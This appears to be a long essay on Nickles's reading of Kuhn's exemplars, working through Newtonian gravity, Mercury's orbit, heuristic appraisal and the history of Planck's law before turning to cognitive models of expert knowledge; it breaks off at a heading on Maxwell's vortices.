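Similarity to an exemplar can't be the only test of whether a problem is worth solving. Nickles says that when the match is obvious enough, scientists leave the problem to graduate students and the more pedestrian investigators. A good problem is close enough to a solved one for known methods to work, but different enough for the result to add something. Exemplars help scientists much more in judging whether known methods will work than in judging whether the result will add something.

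### Guaranteed solutions and the cause of gravity

According to Nickles, Kuhn made the strong claim that the paradigm of a mature science guarantees that skilled scientists can solve its legitimate problems. This might only mean that scientists choose problems to match the solutions they have, which Nickles finds rather uninteresting. He thinks there is a stronger sense, in which a mature field's exemplars "span" its problems, a word he borrows from algebra. This means that the field has at least one exemplar for every major type of problem that its members expect at that stage. By solving those problems, they produce the more refined exemplars they need for the next stage.

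In algebra, a set of vectors spans a space if you can reach every point in it by adding multiples of those vectors. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a flat plane. For instance,

(3, 5, 0) = 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 1, 0)

Two vectors that both have a zero in the third place don't span three-dimensional space, because no multiples of them add up to a vector such as (3, 5, 2). Similarly, exemplars span a field if scientists can solve every acceptable problem in it by combining and adapting them. Scientists can't prove this the way a mathematician can prove that vectors span a space, and they usually discover that their exemplars are insufficient only when nothing they try solves a problem.

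Newtonian mechanics is a fair test of this reading, since few fields have had better exemplars. Newton's law of gravitation gives the strength of the attraction between two bodies but not its cause. Many seventeenth-century scientists thought that matter could move other matter only by pushing it, and they wanted gravity explained that way. In the next century Georges-Louis Le Sage proposed that tiny particles fly through space in all directions. Two bodies shield each other from some of these particles, so the rest push them together with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, as Newton's law requires. But the same particles would also slow the planets down.

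Nickles gives the nature of gravity as the leading example of a problem that scientists once considered genuine and later set aside, without much immediate damage to the paradigm. Kuhn says in *Structure* that scientists could not do without Newton's theory but could not find a mechanism for gravity, and that by the mid-eighteenth century almost all of them had accepted attraction as an innate property of matter.

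The cause of gravity creates a difficulty for the stronger reading. If finding it was a legitimate problem, the exemplars did not span the field. If the problem stopped being legitimate because nobody could solve it, the guarantee holds only in the sense that Nickles finds uninteresting. He could reply that he meant only the problems scientists expected at a given stage, but Huygens and Leibniz asked for the cause of gravity from the start.

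Even a problem with a good exemplar could go either way:

| Problem in Newtonian mechanics | Solved problem to copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The moon's motion | Yes | Solved in 1750 with the existing law |
| The errors in Uranus's path | Yes | Solved in 1846 with a new planet |
| The drift of Mercury's orbit | Yes | Never solved within Newtonian mechanics |
| The cause of gravity | None that worked | Set aside |

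The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun moves around the Sun slightly faster than expected from Newtonian calculations. Le Verrier reported this in 1859. The problem looked like one he had solved for Uranus, so he used that solution as an exemplar and suggested that there were unseen bodies inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for a planet they called Vulcan but never found it. In 1915, Einstein explained the drift with general relativity, without needing an extra planet.

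The guarantee is therefore a belief that scientists hold about their problems, and Nickles sometimes describes it that way. The belief was reasonable for Le Verrier, given the record of Newtonian astronomy, and it made people persist with the problems of the moon and Uranus until they solved them. But Le Verrier could not have learned from it that Mercury was a different sort of problem.

### Recognition, transfer and conversion

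Nickles says Kuhn in effect divided the Meno problem into three problems: recognising a relevant innovation, passing expertise on to other people, and converting one form of knowledge into another, such as a skill into a written statement or the reverse.

A study by the sociologist Harry Collins shows that scientists can know how to recognise a solution without knowing how to produce one. In the early 1970s Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, the TEA laser. They could easily tell whether they had succeeded, because the laser either worked or it didn't. But he found nobody who had built one from published papers alone. The people who succeeded had been in touch with someone who already had a working laser, because builders could pass on in person expertise that they could not fully write down.

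Programmers had trouble getting rules out of experts. Nickles treats this as another failure of transfer, from a human to a machine. It was also a failure of conversion, because programmers needed to give the machine rules, while the experts' knowledge was mainly skill.

Kuhn's account is strongest on transfer, since students acquire expertise by working through exemplars. It also covers half of conversion, because the same exercises turn what students have read into something they can do. Kuhn was mostly negative about the other half, turning skill into statements. As Nickles puts it, neither a full mathematical solution nor the method section of a published experiment expresses all that an expert knows. This is probably true, but people can sometimes put more of a skill into words than Kuhn's account suggests, as the brief instructions for sexing chicks showed.

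### Judging promise

Heuristic appraisal is Nickles's term for judging how promising a problem, method or idea is for future work, as distinct from how well supported it is. He thinks Kuhn dealt with it in essentially the same way as the Meno problem, with scientists using likeness to exemplars both to pick problems and to recognise answers.

A grant abstract in Grantome, a database of research funding, defines this kind of appraisal more fully as asking whether a theory, proposal, instrument or technique will get past the difficulties that block progress and raise interesting new questions. People do this at every stage of research. Even after scientists have accepted a theory, they must decide whether it is a good basis for more work.

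A theory's promise can differ from its support, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose theory A is almost certainly true but leaves only two open problems, each of which a scientist has a 90 per cent chance of solving. She can expect to solve 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 problems. Theory B has only a 20 per cent chance of being true, but would let her solve thirty problems if it were, so her expected total is 30 × 0.2 = 6. On this crude measure, B is more promising than A, even though A has better evidence.

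The measure ignores how important the problems are. It also ignores risk, and a scientist on a three-year contract may sensibly avoid a theory that will probably leave her with nothing. A community can spread the risk by having most members work on A and a few on B. Seselja (2025) cites work by Fleisher that counts dividing labour and avoiding premature consensus among the reasons that promote successful inquiry. Seselja, who calls Nickles's heuristic appraisal "inquisitive appraisal", also argues that appraising one person's inquiry typically gives incommensurable results, with no common scale. If so, neither likeness to exemplars nor my expected totals will yield a single ranking of problems.

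Many philosophers distinguished the context of discovery, where somebody thinks of an idea, from the context of justification, where scientists test it, and they tended to leave discovery to psychology. Nickles notes in *Heuristic appraisal* (2006) that Popper denied that discovery has a logic, despite calling his book *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. Heuristic appraisal fits neither context, because a scientist deciding what to work on next often has the idea already but not the test results. In *Life at the frontier* (2009), Nickles argues that theories of confirmation give her little help because they mostly deal with evidence already collected. He thinks business managers and policy makers face similar decisions.

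Philosophers have since proposed several criteria for judging how promising an idea is. Those listed in *Rationally warranted promise* include how quickly the idea solves problems, its empirical fertility and its potential coherence. The paper also discusses extensions of the best current theory of matter that many people consider worth pursuing, although none has cogent evidence yet. Likeness to an exemplar may be a sign that an idea will solve problems quickly, but it does not replace these criteria, and it would have been a poor guide in the case of Vulcan.

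### The charge of dogmatism

A community that ignores most possible problems may also overlook its own mistakes. Popper described Kuhn's normal scientist as badly taught, a "victim of indoctrination" who applies techniques without asking why, and he thought such work a danger to science and even to civilisation. His follower John Watkins compared Kuhn's scientific community to a religious one. Kindi's *The Kuhnian Strawman* quotes Barnes's summary of the stereotype of Kuhn's account as "long periods of dreary conformity interrupted by brief outbreaks of irrational deviance." Nickles points out that, in terms of Plato's dilemma, the Popperians feared that normal scientists only ever find what they already have.

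Kuhn replied that focused work is the surest way to expose a paradigm's faults, because scientists with exact expectations notice small failures. The case of Mercury's orbit supports this claim. In modern figures, the pull of the other planets turns the orbit by about 532 seconds of arc per century, and the unexplained remainder is about 43. This discrepancy takes more than four thousand years to add up to the apparent width of the full moon. Nobody could have noticed it without decades of calculation by people who took Newton's theory for granted.

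But this only helps with faults that show up as a wrong result. Scientists who set aside the cause of gravity made no calculation about it that could produce an anomaly. And noticing an anomaly doesn't tell anyone what to do about it. Astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory during the roughly sixty years after the *Principia* that they waited for a solution to the moon's motion, but the theory turned out to be wrong about Mercury after they had waited 56 years for a solution there.

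Samuel Schindler, in *Normal Science: not uncritical or dogmatic*, argues that Kuhn never held the view Popper attacked. He finds that "dogma" and related words occur only twice in *Structure*, once about ancient Greek science and once about theology. Kuhn gave a 1961 paper called "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", but he later refused to let anyone reprint it. Before a London colloquium in 1965, he insisted that the organisers drop "Dogma and Revolution" from the title of his session. Schindler admits one exception, a 1970 paper in which Kuhn described normal science as "abandoning critical discourse".

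Schindler mainly argues that scientists have good reasons for adopting a paradigm. It has solved problems that its rivals could not, which gives them grounds to expect more success on similar problems. Every theory conflicts with some observations, so scientists who rejected theories at the first conflict would have none to work with. Keeping a theory is not dogmatic if there is good evidence for it and no better alternative. Popper himself conceded that science needs some dogmatism, because scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out how powerful their theories are. He and Kuhn therefore disagree mostly about how much dogmatism science needs and for how long, and the cases of the moon and Mercury suggest that no fixed period would be right.

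This refutes the charge that normal scientists have no reasons for their commitment, but it is a weaker answer to concerns about their training. Kuhn wrote that students accept theories on the authority of teachers and textbooks, not because of evidence. Schindler replies that this is true of students but not of mature researchers. But Kuhn also treated training and research as much the same activity, so it is hard to limit that authority to the classroom. Schindler is right that people can outgrow what their teachers told them, but they may not notice when they need to, because their teachers also trained their sense of which problems matter.

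### Before a paradigm and during a crisis

If scientists recognise good problems and answers by their likeness to exemplars, they should have trouble when they have no agreed exemplars. Nickles accepts this. He says that recognition, transfer and conversion all become serious obstacles to routine work before a field has a paradigm and again when the paradigm is in crisis. (How a field gets its first exemplars is a separate difficulty.)

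Kuhn gives the example of some eighteenth-century experimenters who measured electrical attraction with devices like a pan balance. Their results were neither simple nor consistent, and other scientists paid them little attention. Only someone with a later paradigm can see what those results reveal about electricity. The experimenters had found something worth knowing but could not recognise it, which is the problem Meno raised. Coulomb did better because he already had the later paradigm.

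In a crisis, scientists still have exemplars but no longer agree on which to follow. A proposal that stays close to the old exemplars may not help, but if it departs too far from them, it may not look like a contribution to the field. Nickles doubts that Aristotle would have had any idea what to do with a quantum mechanics textbook that fell at his feet. Kuhn made the problem worse by claiming that rival paradigms are incommensurable, with no common standard. Nickles thinks Kuhn's more radical claims make it unclear how inquiry is possible during a revolution. Kuhn had made a similar complaint about the Popperian slogan of permanent revolution.

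Kuhn answered in the Postscript that the two sides may still share enough exemplars and values to communicate to some degree. For example, Newtonian astronomers had calculated the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit themselves, so when Einstein's theory gave 43 seconds of arc per century, they could see that he had solved their problem, however strange they found his idea of gravity. Both sides also valued accurate predictions. Kuhn thought a new paradigm was especially likely to win people over if it was strikingly more precise than the old one.

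The more the two sides share, the less radical the revolution is, and Nickles describes Kuhn as backtracking with this answer from some of his more radical-looking claims. That seems worth accepting, since a revolution in which nobody could recognise the other side's results would be hard to tell from a change of subject. But Kuhn does not say how much overlap is enough, and it presumably varies from one revolution to another.

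Overlap also helps less with judging promise than with recognising an answer. According to a review published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Chris Haufe objects that Kuhn's only reason for considering a theory more promising when it satisfies the shared values is that the community rewards scientists for satisfying them. By that reasoning, Haufe says, a community that rewarded hilariousness could treat it as a sign of promise too. The objection seems less damaging for accuracy, because a theory's accurate predictions so far give some reason to expect more. It is harder to answer when a new theory has few results and scientists must decide whether to work on it.

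Einstein worked on gravity for about eight years before he could explain Mercury's orbit. In 1913 Max Planck reportedly advised him against working on the problem, saying that he would not succeed and that nobody would believe him if he did. Planck had trained on much the same physics as Einstein and shared most of his standards, but he still misjudged the problem.

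## Where exemplars come from and how they change

Planck and Einstein could compare new problems with ones that earlier physicists had solved. On Kuhn's account, those physicists had worked from solved problems too. Nickles points out that this seems to lead to a vicious regress. If every solution adapts an earlier one, there can be no first solution, and a case-based system cannot get its first cases by case-based reasoning. Nor can it get its measure of similarity that way, because it needs the measure to retrieve any case.

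Case-based programs avoid the regress because they start from something other than cases. The engineers at Electric Boat used their old rules to fill the first case library. CASEY could have started with no cases, since its causal model could diagnose a patient without them. A young science has no designer, and it rarely has a theory as good as CASEY's to start from.

### Traditions that divide and cross

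Nickles finds in Kuhn the view that new traditions come from older ones that divide or cross. On this view, a historian who finds work that doesn't fit the tradition he is studying should look for another tradition where it does, then find out how the two met. Galileo's work on projectiles and the pendulum seemed to come from nowhere until Pierre Duhem and other historians uncovered the medieval and Renaissance traditions behind it.

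Sadi Carnot's debt to engineering shows how an exemplar can cross from one field to another. His father Lazare, an engineer, had written a general theory of machines. Lazare argued that a machine wastes motion when its parts collide, so water should meet a mill wheel without a shock. Sadi trained at the École Polytechnique and wanted to know how much work an engine could get from a given quantity of heat. He compared caloric, the supposed substance of heat, to the water that drives a wheel. He reasoned that the power of heat depends on the amount of caloric and its fall in temperature, just as the power of a waterfall depends on the amount of water and the height of the fall.

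In a heat engine, the counterpart of a shock is contact between a hot body and a cold one, which lets heat drop without doing any work. An ideal engine would avoid such contact and could therefore run backwards, using work to lift heat from cold to hot. A more efficient engine could drive the ideal one backwards and still have work left over, so the pair would produce work forever without fuel. Carnot ruled this out and concluded that no engine working between the same two temperatures can be more efficient than the ideal one.

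By analogy with water, which leaves a mill wheel in the same quantity as it arrived, Carnot also wrongly assumed that an engine discards as much caloric as it takes in. An ideal engine that takes in 100 joules of heat at 400 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and discards heat at 300 kelvins does 100 × (1 − 300/400) = 25 joules of work, so it discards only 75 joules. His conclusion about the best possible engine was still correct, but his argument for it needed repair.

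This history pushes the regress back without ending it. Carnot learned from engine builders and from his father, they learned from millwrights, and at some point people must have solved a problem without an earlier solution to adapt. They may have done it by accident or by trial and error, but neither is case-based reasoning. A historian of physics can leave those first solutions unexplained, just as a biologist can explain how whales descended from land mammals without explaining how life began. The regress is a more serious problem for anyone who thinks that all problem solving adapts earlier solutions. Nickles says that Kuhn's answer "does not seem to be purely question begging" and that the matter needs a great deal more study.

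The measure of similarity is harder to explain. Some of it is probably inborn, since babies treat certain sounds and shapes as alike before anyone corrects them. The rest comes from training, but training teaches people to see similarities within a tradition. Carnot compared steam engines to water wheels, which belonged to different traditions, and no exercise had taught him to treat one as a kind of the other. He knew about both, which helps explain why he could make the comparison, but other French engineers also knew about both and didn't make it. Kuhn's acquired similarity relation therefore explains least when a new tradition begins.

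### Why a field cannot vote itself a paradigm

Nickles explains why a field can't start solving puzzles just by agreeing on a paradigm. Many researchers outside the physical sciences took *Structure* to recommend this, because they thought physics owed its steady progress to a shared paradigm, but Kuhn disowned that use of his book. Agreement can't create the conditions a paradigm needs. The things a science studies have to fall into clusters, as Johnny's birds did, and people must be able to find those clusters with human senses, brains and institutions. Somebody must also have solved a few basic problems, so that others have something to copy. Nickles adds that Kuhn rejected the Enlightenment hope of replacing old traditions with a rationally planned enterprise.

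Phrenologists in 1820s Edinburgh had a society, a journal and a largely agreed map of which part of the skull revealed which trait, and they could train newcomers to read a head. They shared a sense of similarity and what they took to be model solutions, but they had solved nothing, because the shape of a skull doesn't reveal character. A community can evidently be wrong about whether it has exemplars, so its members can't establish that they meet Kuhn's conditions just by consulting one another.

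### Planck's law from 1900 to 1924

Even a real solution may not keep the meaning its discoverer gave it. Nickles illustrates this with Planck's law for black-body radiation, the light and heat that fill a closed oven at a steady temperature. The mixture of frequencies depends only on the temperature, whatever the oven is made of. According to Klein (1961), this universality attracted Planck, who until then had spent most of his career on the second law of thermodynamics.

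In 1900 he found a formula that fitted the measurements. If ρ is the energy of the radiation per unit of volume and frequency,

ρ = (8πν²/*c*³) × *h*ν/(eˣ − 1), with *x* = *h*ν/*kT*

Here ν is the frequency, *c* the speed of light, *T* the temperature, *k* a constant from the theory of gases, and *h* a new constant. Planck imagined the oven walls as full of tiny electrical oscillators. He took the factor 8πν²/*c*³ from electrodynamics and multiplied it by the average energy of an oscillator. To find that average, he borrowed a method Ludwig Boltzmann had used for gases. He divided the energy into equal elements of size *h*ν and counted the ways to share them among the oscillators. For example, two oscillators can share three elements in four ways (3 and 0, 2 and 1, 1 and 2, 0 and 3).

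Physicists have usually taken this to mean that Planck's oscillators could have only energies that were whole multiples of *h*ν. In *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity, 1894-1912* (1978), Kuhn argued instead that Planck was still doing classical physics, in which an oscillator can have any energy, and that the discontinuity emerged in 1905 and after. On this view, Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest misread Planck and found something more radical than Planck had intended.

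Kuhn's account remains disputed. Galison's review, *Kuhn and the Quantum Controversy*, called the book a major and already controversial reassessment. Staley, in *Reading Black-Body Theory*, mentions a 1984 article, later reprinted as the book's afterword, as a sign that Kuhn had trouble convincing his contemporaries. According to *Planck, the quantum, and the historians*, historians then argued for more than twenty years over what Planck had thought. But physicists reworked Planck's law many times, whatever Planck had meant by it, so if Kuhn was wrong, Nickles would lose only the claim that the reworking began with a misreading.

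Einstein and Ehrenfest were also asking how to avoid the infinite total energy that classical physics predicts. Classical physics gives every vibration in the oven the same average energy, *kT*, and the number of possible vibrations increases without limit at higher frequencies. Ehrenfest (1906) returned to Planck's theory in *Zur Planckschen Strahlungstheorie*, when Planck's lectures on heat radiation came out. He and Einstein both saw that restricting each vibration's energy to whole multiples of *h*ν removes the difficulty. The average energy then falls to *x*/(eˣ − 1) times *kT*, which is 95 per cent of the classical value when *x* is 0.1 but only about 0.05 per cent when *x* is 10. At high frequencies a single step requires so much energy that hardly any vibration can take it.

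In 1909 Einstein used the law to work out how much the energy fluctuates. If a vibration has on average *n* quanta (units of *h*ν), the variance, which measures the spread around that average, is

*n* + *n*²

Independent particles would give only the *n* term, and classical waves only the *n*² term. At low frequencies, where *n* might be 100, the two terms are 100 and 10,000, so the radiation fluctuates almost like waves. At high frequencies, where *n* might be 0.01, they are 0.01 and 0.0001, so it fluctuates almost like particles. The formula had implied this since 1900, but nobody could have seen it just by looking at the formula. Nickles observes that even purely logical consequences take work to find unless they are trivial.

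The next year Peter Debye derived the law without oscillators in the walls, by applying the quantum condition directly to the vibrations of the radiation. Ehrenfest extended the condition to other systems with what he called the adiabatic principle. If you slowly shorten a swinging pendulum to a quarter of its length, its frequency and the energy of its swing both double, so energy divided by frequency stays the same. A system that starts with a whole number of quanta therefore keeps that number through any such slow change. Physicists could imagine slowly deforming Planck's oscillator into another system and work out which energies the new system may have.

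By 1916 Niels Bohr had applied quantum ideas to atoms, and Einstein used atoms of this kind to derive the law again. In the simplest case, *N*₁ atoms are in a lower state and *N*₂ in a higher one. Radiation lifts atoms at the rate *B*ρ*N*₁. They drop back spontaneously at the rate *AN*₂, and Einstein supposed that radiation also makes them drop, at the rate *B*ρ*N*₂. In equilibrium the two directions balance:

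*B*ρ*N*₁ = (*A* + *B*ρ)*N*₂

At temperature *T* the ratio *N*₁/*N*₂ is eˣ, so

ρ = (*A*/*B*)/(eˣ − 1)

This has the form of Planck's law, and Einstein derived it without counting energy elements. But he needed an older law of Wilhelm Wien's to find how *A*/*B* depends on frequency, and he conceded that calculating *A* and *B* themselves would require a new electrodynamics. The emission that radiation sets off, which he introduced to make the balance work, later became the basis of the laser.

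All these derivations still leaned on classical physics somewhere. In 1924 Satyendra Nath Bose removed it. He treated light quanta as particles with momentum *p* = *h*ν/*c* and divided the space of their possible positions and momenta into cells of size *h*³. For a unit volume, the number of cells with momentum between *p* and *p* + d*p*, doubled because light has two polarisations, is

8π*p*² d*p*/*h*³ = 8πν² dν/*c*³

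Planck had taken this factor from electrodynamics. Bose then counted arrangements by how many quanta each cell contains, regardless of which quanta they are. If each quantum has its own identity, two quanta can be arranged in two cells in four ways, and they share a cell in half of them. Bose counted only three arrangements, two of which have both quanta in the same cell. Counting this way gave him the rest of Planck's law.

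Einstein immediately applied Bose's counting to a gas of atoms. Ehrenfest objected that this counting does not treat the particles as independent. *Einstein's quantum theory of the monatomic ideal gas* (2010) describes a further paper, partly a response to Ehrenfest, in which Einstein avoided counting. He relied on arguments about slow changes and physical dimensions, which he knew from his earlier work on radiation and solids, and on his belief that a gas of atoms is completely analogous to a gas of light quanta. Nickles notes that Einstein's work on the gas pointed towards treating matter as waves too, and helped lay the ground for Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics.

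### Going back to the same result

Nickles calls research of this kind multipass, because scientists keep returning to a result and giving it new content. In the sequence that led to Bernoulli's water jet, people carried a method from one problem to the next. With Planck's law, the formula stayed the same for 24 years while physicists changed its derivation and their idea of what it describes. The overall change looks like a revolution, although most of the steps were careful work on an equation physicists already had.

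Nickles thinks Kuhn knew this from writing his history of the quantum but never made enough of it in his theory. If he had done so in *Structure*, he would have found normal science less rigid and needed sudden revolutions less to explain large changes. This seems right as a criticism of the theory, but it is less clear that the episode counts as normal science. Nickles says Einstein and Ehrenfest started in "somewhat the same tradition" as Planck, but few physicists accepted light quanta before the 1920s. In 1913 Planck and three colleagues recommended Einstein for the Prussian Academy and asked its members not to hold the idea against him. If the people who knew the tradition best thought one of the steps was a mistake, the sequence was not wholly routine.

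Ordinary case-based programs don't usually go back to a successful solution to see what else follows from it, though they may correct the index of an old case or merge it with a near duplicate. A library that had stored Planck's law in 1900 with his own derivation would have been correct but would have contained almost none of what made the law important.

### Exemplars that move

Kuhn's description of exemplars as concrete historical achievements suggests that they don't change. Nickles objects that textbooks and working scientists use an idealised version of the achievement, written later and with most of its context removed. Planck is again a good example, since most physics textbooks get his discovery wrong, according to Nauenberg (2016). In the common textbook story, he was trying to avoid the infinite energy of classical theory, which physicists call the ultraviolet catastrophe. But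 Planck was apparently unaware of this problem in 1900. Einstein and Ehrenfest were the ones asking about it, and Ehrenfest named it several years later.

Nickles argues that scientists have to read old work in the light of current problems for it to be useful to them, so this isn't just carelessness. They even do it to their own work. When Kuhn and his colleagues interviewed the founders of quantum physics in the 1960s, they found that Bohr and others could not correctly recall the problems they had faced when young. Nickles also cites a 1993 study by Kim Vicente and William Brewer, who found that scientists misremember published findings in ways that fit their current theories.

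For a physics student, the cleaned-up version is probably the better exemplar. She needs to learn how whole multiples of *h*ν lead to the formula, and Planck's own route would take her through a theory of oscillators that physicists have since abandoned. The cleaned-up version does more harm when people want a lesson about method. In textbooks Planck meets a crisis with a bold hypothesis, whereas in Kuhn's account he pursues a conservative programme and others discover what he has done. An official who took the textbook story as her model would fund different people from one who took Kuhn's, so Nickles's advice to use historical episodes as exemplars depends on getting the history right.

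Researchers also change an exemplar while using it. Nickles calls fitting a problem to an exemplar a "two-way street". Researchers can reshape the problem until it resembles the solved one, or reinterpret the solved one until it resembles the problem. Einstein reinterpreted a solved problem when he treated the radiation law as a law about particles. Nickles suggests that later scientists may have stretched another exemplar, Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, almost beyond recognition. According to the sociologist Augustine Brannigan, Mendel was investigating hybrids, and biologists made his paper the founding work of genetics only in 1900, when they were interested in heredity.

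A critic could say that this makes matching too easy, since anything will fit an exemplar that can be changed freely. Planck's case was constrained because every new derivation had to end in the same formula, and the formula had to agree with measurements of real ovens. Bose's way of counting quanta seemed absurd to Ehrenfest, but Bose could use it because it gave the right spectrum. Mendel's ratios provided a similar constraint for the biologists of 1900. Without any such constraint, an exemplar could change until it matched whatever people wanted to do, and Nickles doesn't say what would prevent this.

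Nickles notes that scientists often call a solution an exemplar only in retrospect, since they usually can't tell in advance which solutions will become useful models. Klein asks why almost five years passed before anyone took up Planck's solution. During those years it was a good solved problem, but hardly anyone modelled other work on it. Nickles later added that if exemplars never change, Kuhn can explain a fundamentally new one only as a sudden flash of insight that spreads from person to person, which is close to the romantic picture of discovery that normal science was meant to replace.

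### Variation, selection and transmission

Near the end of *Structure*, Kuhn compared the growth of science to biological evolution, which produces ever more specialised forms without aiming at a goal. According to Lewens's *The Meaning of Science* (2015), he was still working on a book about the idea when he died in 1996. Nickles thinks Kuhn should have applied the comparison to normal science as well, because normal science has everything evolution needs. Scientists produce variation when they propose competing puzzles and solutions. The community selects among these by its trained sense of similarity and transmits the winners through papers, textbooks and teaching. Nickles says evolution "cannot fail to occur" under these conditions if the environment changes slowly.

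On this account, the community overlooks proposals too unlike its exemplars and gains little from copies, so moderately original work should do best. Historians could check this, and there is some evidence for it. In 2013 Brian Uzzi and three colleagues examined 17.9 million papers to see which journals each one cited together. Papers with mostly conventional pairings and a few very unusual ones were about twice as likely as the average paper to become highly cited. But Kuhn had already said, without relying on natural selection, that scientists must balance tradition and innovation.

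An evolutionary explanation is informative when we can tell which variants are fitter without waiting to see which survive. During a drought in the Galápagos in 1977, finches with deep beaks survived better because they could crack the large, hard seeds that were left, and a biologist can measure beaks and seeds without counting survivors. Nickles defines the fitness of an exemplar as its agreement with the state of the art as the scientific community defines it, not directly as its fit with reality. By that standard, a good phrenological reading was fit in Edinburgh in the 1820s. If the community's approval both defines fitness and determines which solutions survive, "the fittest solutions survive" comes close to saying that scientists keep the solutions they approve of.

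Nickles could reply that a community's standards include agreement with measurement, at least in physics. That would save the account, but most of the explanation would then come from the measurements. We would say that Bose's derivation succeeded because it gave the right spectrum without borrowing from classical theory, and the word "selection" would add little.

The comparison is more useful for correcting how people tell the history than for describing how a particular variant gets chosen. It leads historians to look for small steps and several sources where a textbook credits a single discoverer, and it shows that a long series of modest changes can produce a result nobody was aiming for. But "selection by the community" only loosely describes what happened to Bose's derivation. Bose was a little-known physicist in Dacca when he sent it to Einstein in 1924. Einstein, who had been reworking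 the same formula for almost twenty years, chose it on his own, translated it into German himself and had it published.

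## Whether experts store cases, schemas or mental models

Einstein could quickly see the value of Bose's derivation because he knew Planck's law so well, but his papers don't show what form that knowledge took. He may have remembered particular derivations, or a general pattern they shared. Kuhn said little about how experts store such knowledge. Nickles would have liked to ask him whether case-based reasoning, schema theory or neural networks came closest to the account of thinking in *Structure*, and whether that account needed more than one of them.

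A small problem makes the options easier to compare. A physicist who has never studied floating bodies sees a sealed tube, weighted at the bottom, floating upright in a lake with *h* = 0.25 m of its length under water. Someone pushes it down and lets go, and she wants to know how long it takes to bob up and down once.

Let the tube have cross-section *A* and the water density ρ. When the tube is a distance *x* below its resting position, it pushes aside an extra volume *Ax* of water, so the water pushes back with an extra force ρ*gAx*. A floating body has the same mass as the water it displaces at rest, which here is ρ*Ah*. Newton's second law gives

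ρ*Ah* d²*x*/d*t*² = −ρ*gAx*

The density and the cross-section cancel, so the period is 2π√(*h*/*g*), or 1.00 second. A pendulum 25 cm long has the same period for small swings. The calculation ignores the water that the tube drags along. If this water had a tenth of the tube's mass, the period would be about 1.05 seconds.

### Four things training could have left

The physicist may have stored separate cases, each a solved problem that she can compare with the new one. Perhaps she recalls a weight on a spring, where the force pulling the weight back was a stiffness *k* times the displacement and the period was 2π√(*m*/*k*). She sees that ρ*gA* takes the place of *k* in the new problem, and she reuses the rest of the solution. A colleague who recalled a pendulum could get the same answer by matching the depth of the tube with the length of the string. If experts work this way, it should matter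 which problems they have solved, and someone who worked on a floating cork last week should have an advantage.

Her training may instead have left her with a schema, which has slots and default values. A schema for oscillators would have slots for what moves, its mass and how strongly something pulls it back, along with the formula that connects them. She would fill the slots with the values for the tube, without recalling any particular spring. Nickles illustrates defaults with our assumption that a dentist's office has a ceiling. An oscillator schema might have the default that nothing else moves with the body, in which case she would answer 1.00 second without considering the water. Nickles is tempted to regard Kuhn's acquired similarity relation as a schema, or set of schemas, specific to one field.

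A mental model is an internal representation of a system that a person can inspect or run in imagination. The physicist might picture the tube going down, the water under it moving aside, and the water flowing back as the tube rises. She could infer from this that the water's mass matters, even if no problem she had solved included such an effect. But she could hardly get the figure of 1.00 second from the picture, so she would also need an equation.

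Training may instead have only changed the connections in her brain's neural network, so that a bobbing tube now prompts the right equation. David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton described a small artificial network of this kind in 1986. It had 40 units, each representing a feature of a room, such as an oven or a bathtub, and people's descriptions of rooms determined the strengths of the connections. When the researchers switched on "ceiling" and "oven", the connections activated the units for other things that kitchens usually contain. The network behaved as if it had a schema for kitchens, though no single part of it stored one.

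Nickles asks whether the brain could discard textbook examples after being trained on them. An artificial network can, since it keeps only its connections after training. But those connections may still preserve individual examples. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text word for word. The answer "changed connections" therefore describes how a brain could hold cases, schemas or models, more than it competes with them. In *Kuhn, Cognitive Science, and Conceptual Change*, Chen, Barker and colleagues summarise Nickles as making the same point about schemas, which a network could implement without using rules.

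### Schemas for things and for events

Historians of science have tried to use schemas to explain scientific change. Tweney (2006) reviews *The Cognitive Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, in which Hanne Andersen, Peter Barker and Xiang Chen analyse several episodes with frames. A frame is a type of schema that lists a thing's attributes, the values each can take, and the constraints between them. Seventeenth-century naturalists divided birds into water birds, with webbed feet and rounded beaks, and land birds, with clawed feet and pointed beaks. South American birds called screamers have webbed feet and pointed beaks, a combination the frame ruled out. In the 1830s Carl Sundevall dealt with them by adding a category and new attributes.

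The book also uses frames to explain why physicists ignored the chemist Ida Noddack in 1934, when she suggested that uranium nuclei might break into much lighter elements. They accepted the same idea from Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch in 1939. Noddack's reasons came from chemistry, and the physicists' frame for nuclear disintegration could not accommodate them. This explanation is plausible, but stored cases would also explain the physicists' response, because in every nuclear reaction they then knew, the nucleus had changed only slightly. Tweney adds that all the book's examples describe groups or the finished work of individuals. They reveal little about how Kepler, for instance, came to change his own concept of an orbit.

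Frames also represent objects better than events. An event has values that change over time, so it seems to need a new frame for each interval. Tweney mentions a study by Chen of the astronomer John Herschel, who thought of a light wave as an object when the leading advocates of the wave theory had come to treat it as an event. This made little difference to his understanding of reflection and refraction, but he got polarisation partly wrong. A bobbing tube is also an event. Some cognitive scientists think people represent events with mental models, which they can run.

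### Theories as families of models

The philosopher Ronald Giere linked mental models to Kuhn's exemplars. For Giere, a theory is roughly a collection of related models, each an idealised system that scientists define. A simple harmonic oscillator, for instance, is anything pulled back towards its resting place by a force exactly proportional to its displacement. The definition can't be false, and probably nothing in the world fits it exactly. Scientists make a claim about the world by adding what Giere calls a theoretical hypothesis, for example that the tube's motion is simple harmonic to a good approximation.

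The accuracy of the approximation depends on the case. For a pendulum that swings 10 degrees to each side, the true period is only 0.2 per cent longer than the model's. At 30 degrees it is 1.7 per cent longer, and at 90 degrees 18 per cent. A physicist who needs better accuracy can use another model in the family, such as an oscillator with friction.

This matches how textbooks teach mechanics, but it doesn't fit well with Kuhn's view. Giere thinks a hypothesis should specify in what respects the real system resembles the model, and how closely. Kuhn thought scientists can do without an answer to the question "Similar with respect to what?", though the answer is easy to give for the pendulum. Giere's models are also abstract systems that any number of people can study, so they don't determine what an individual physicist has in her memory.

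### Maxwell's vortices

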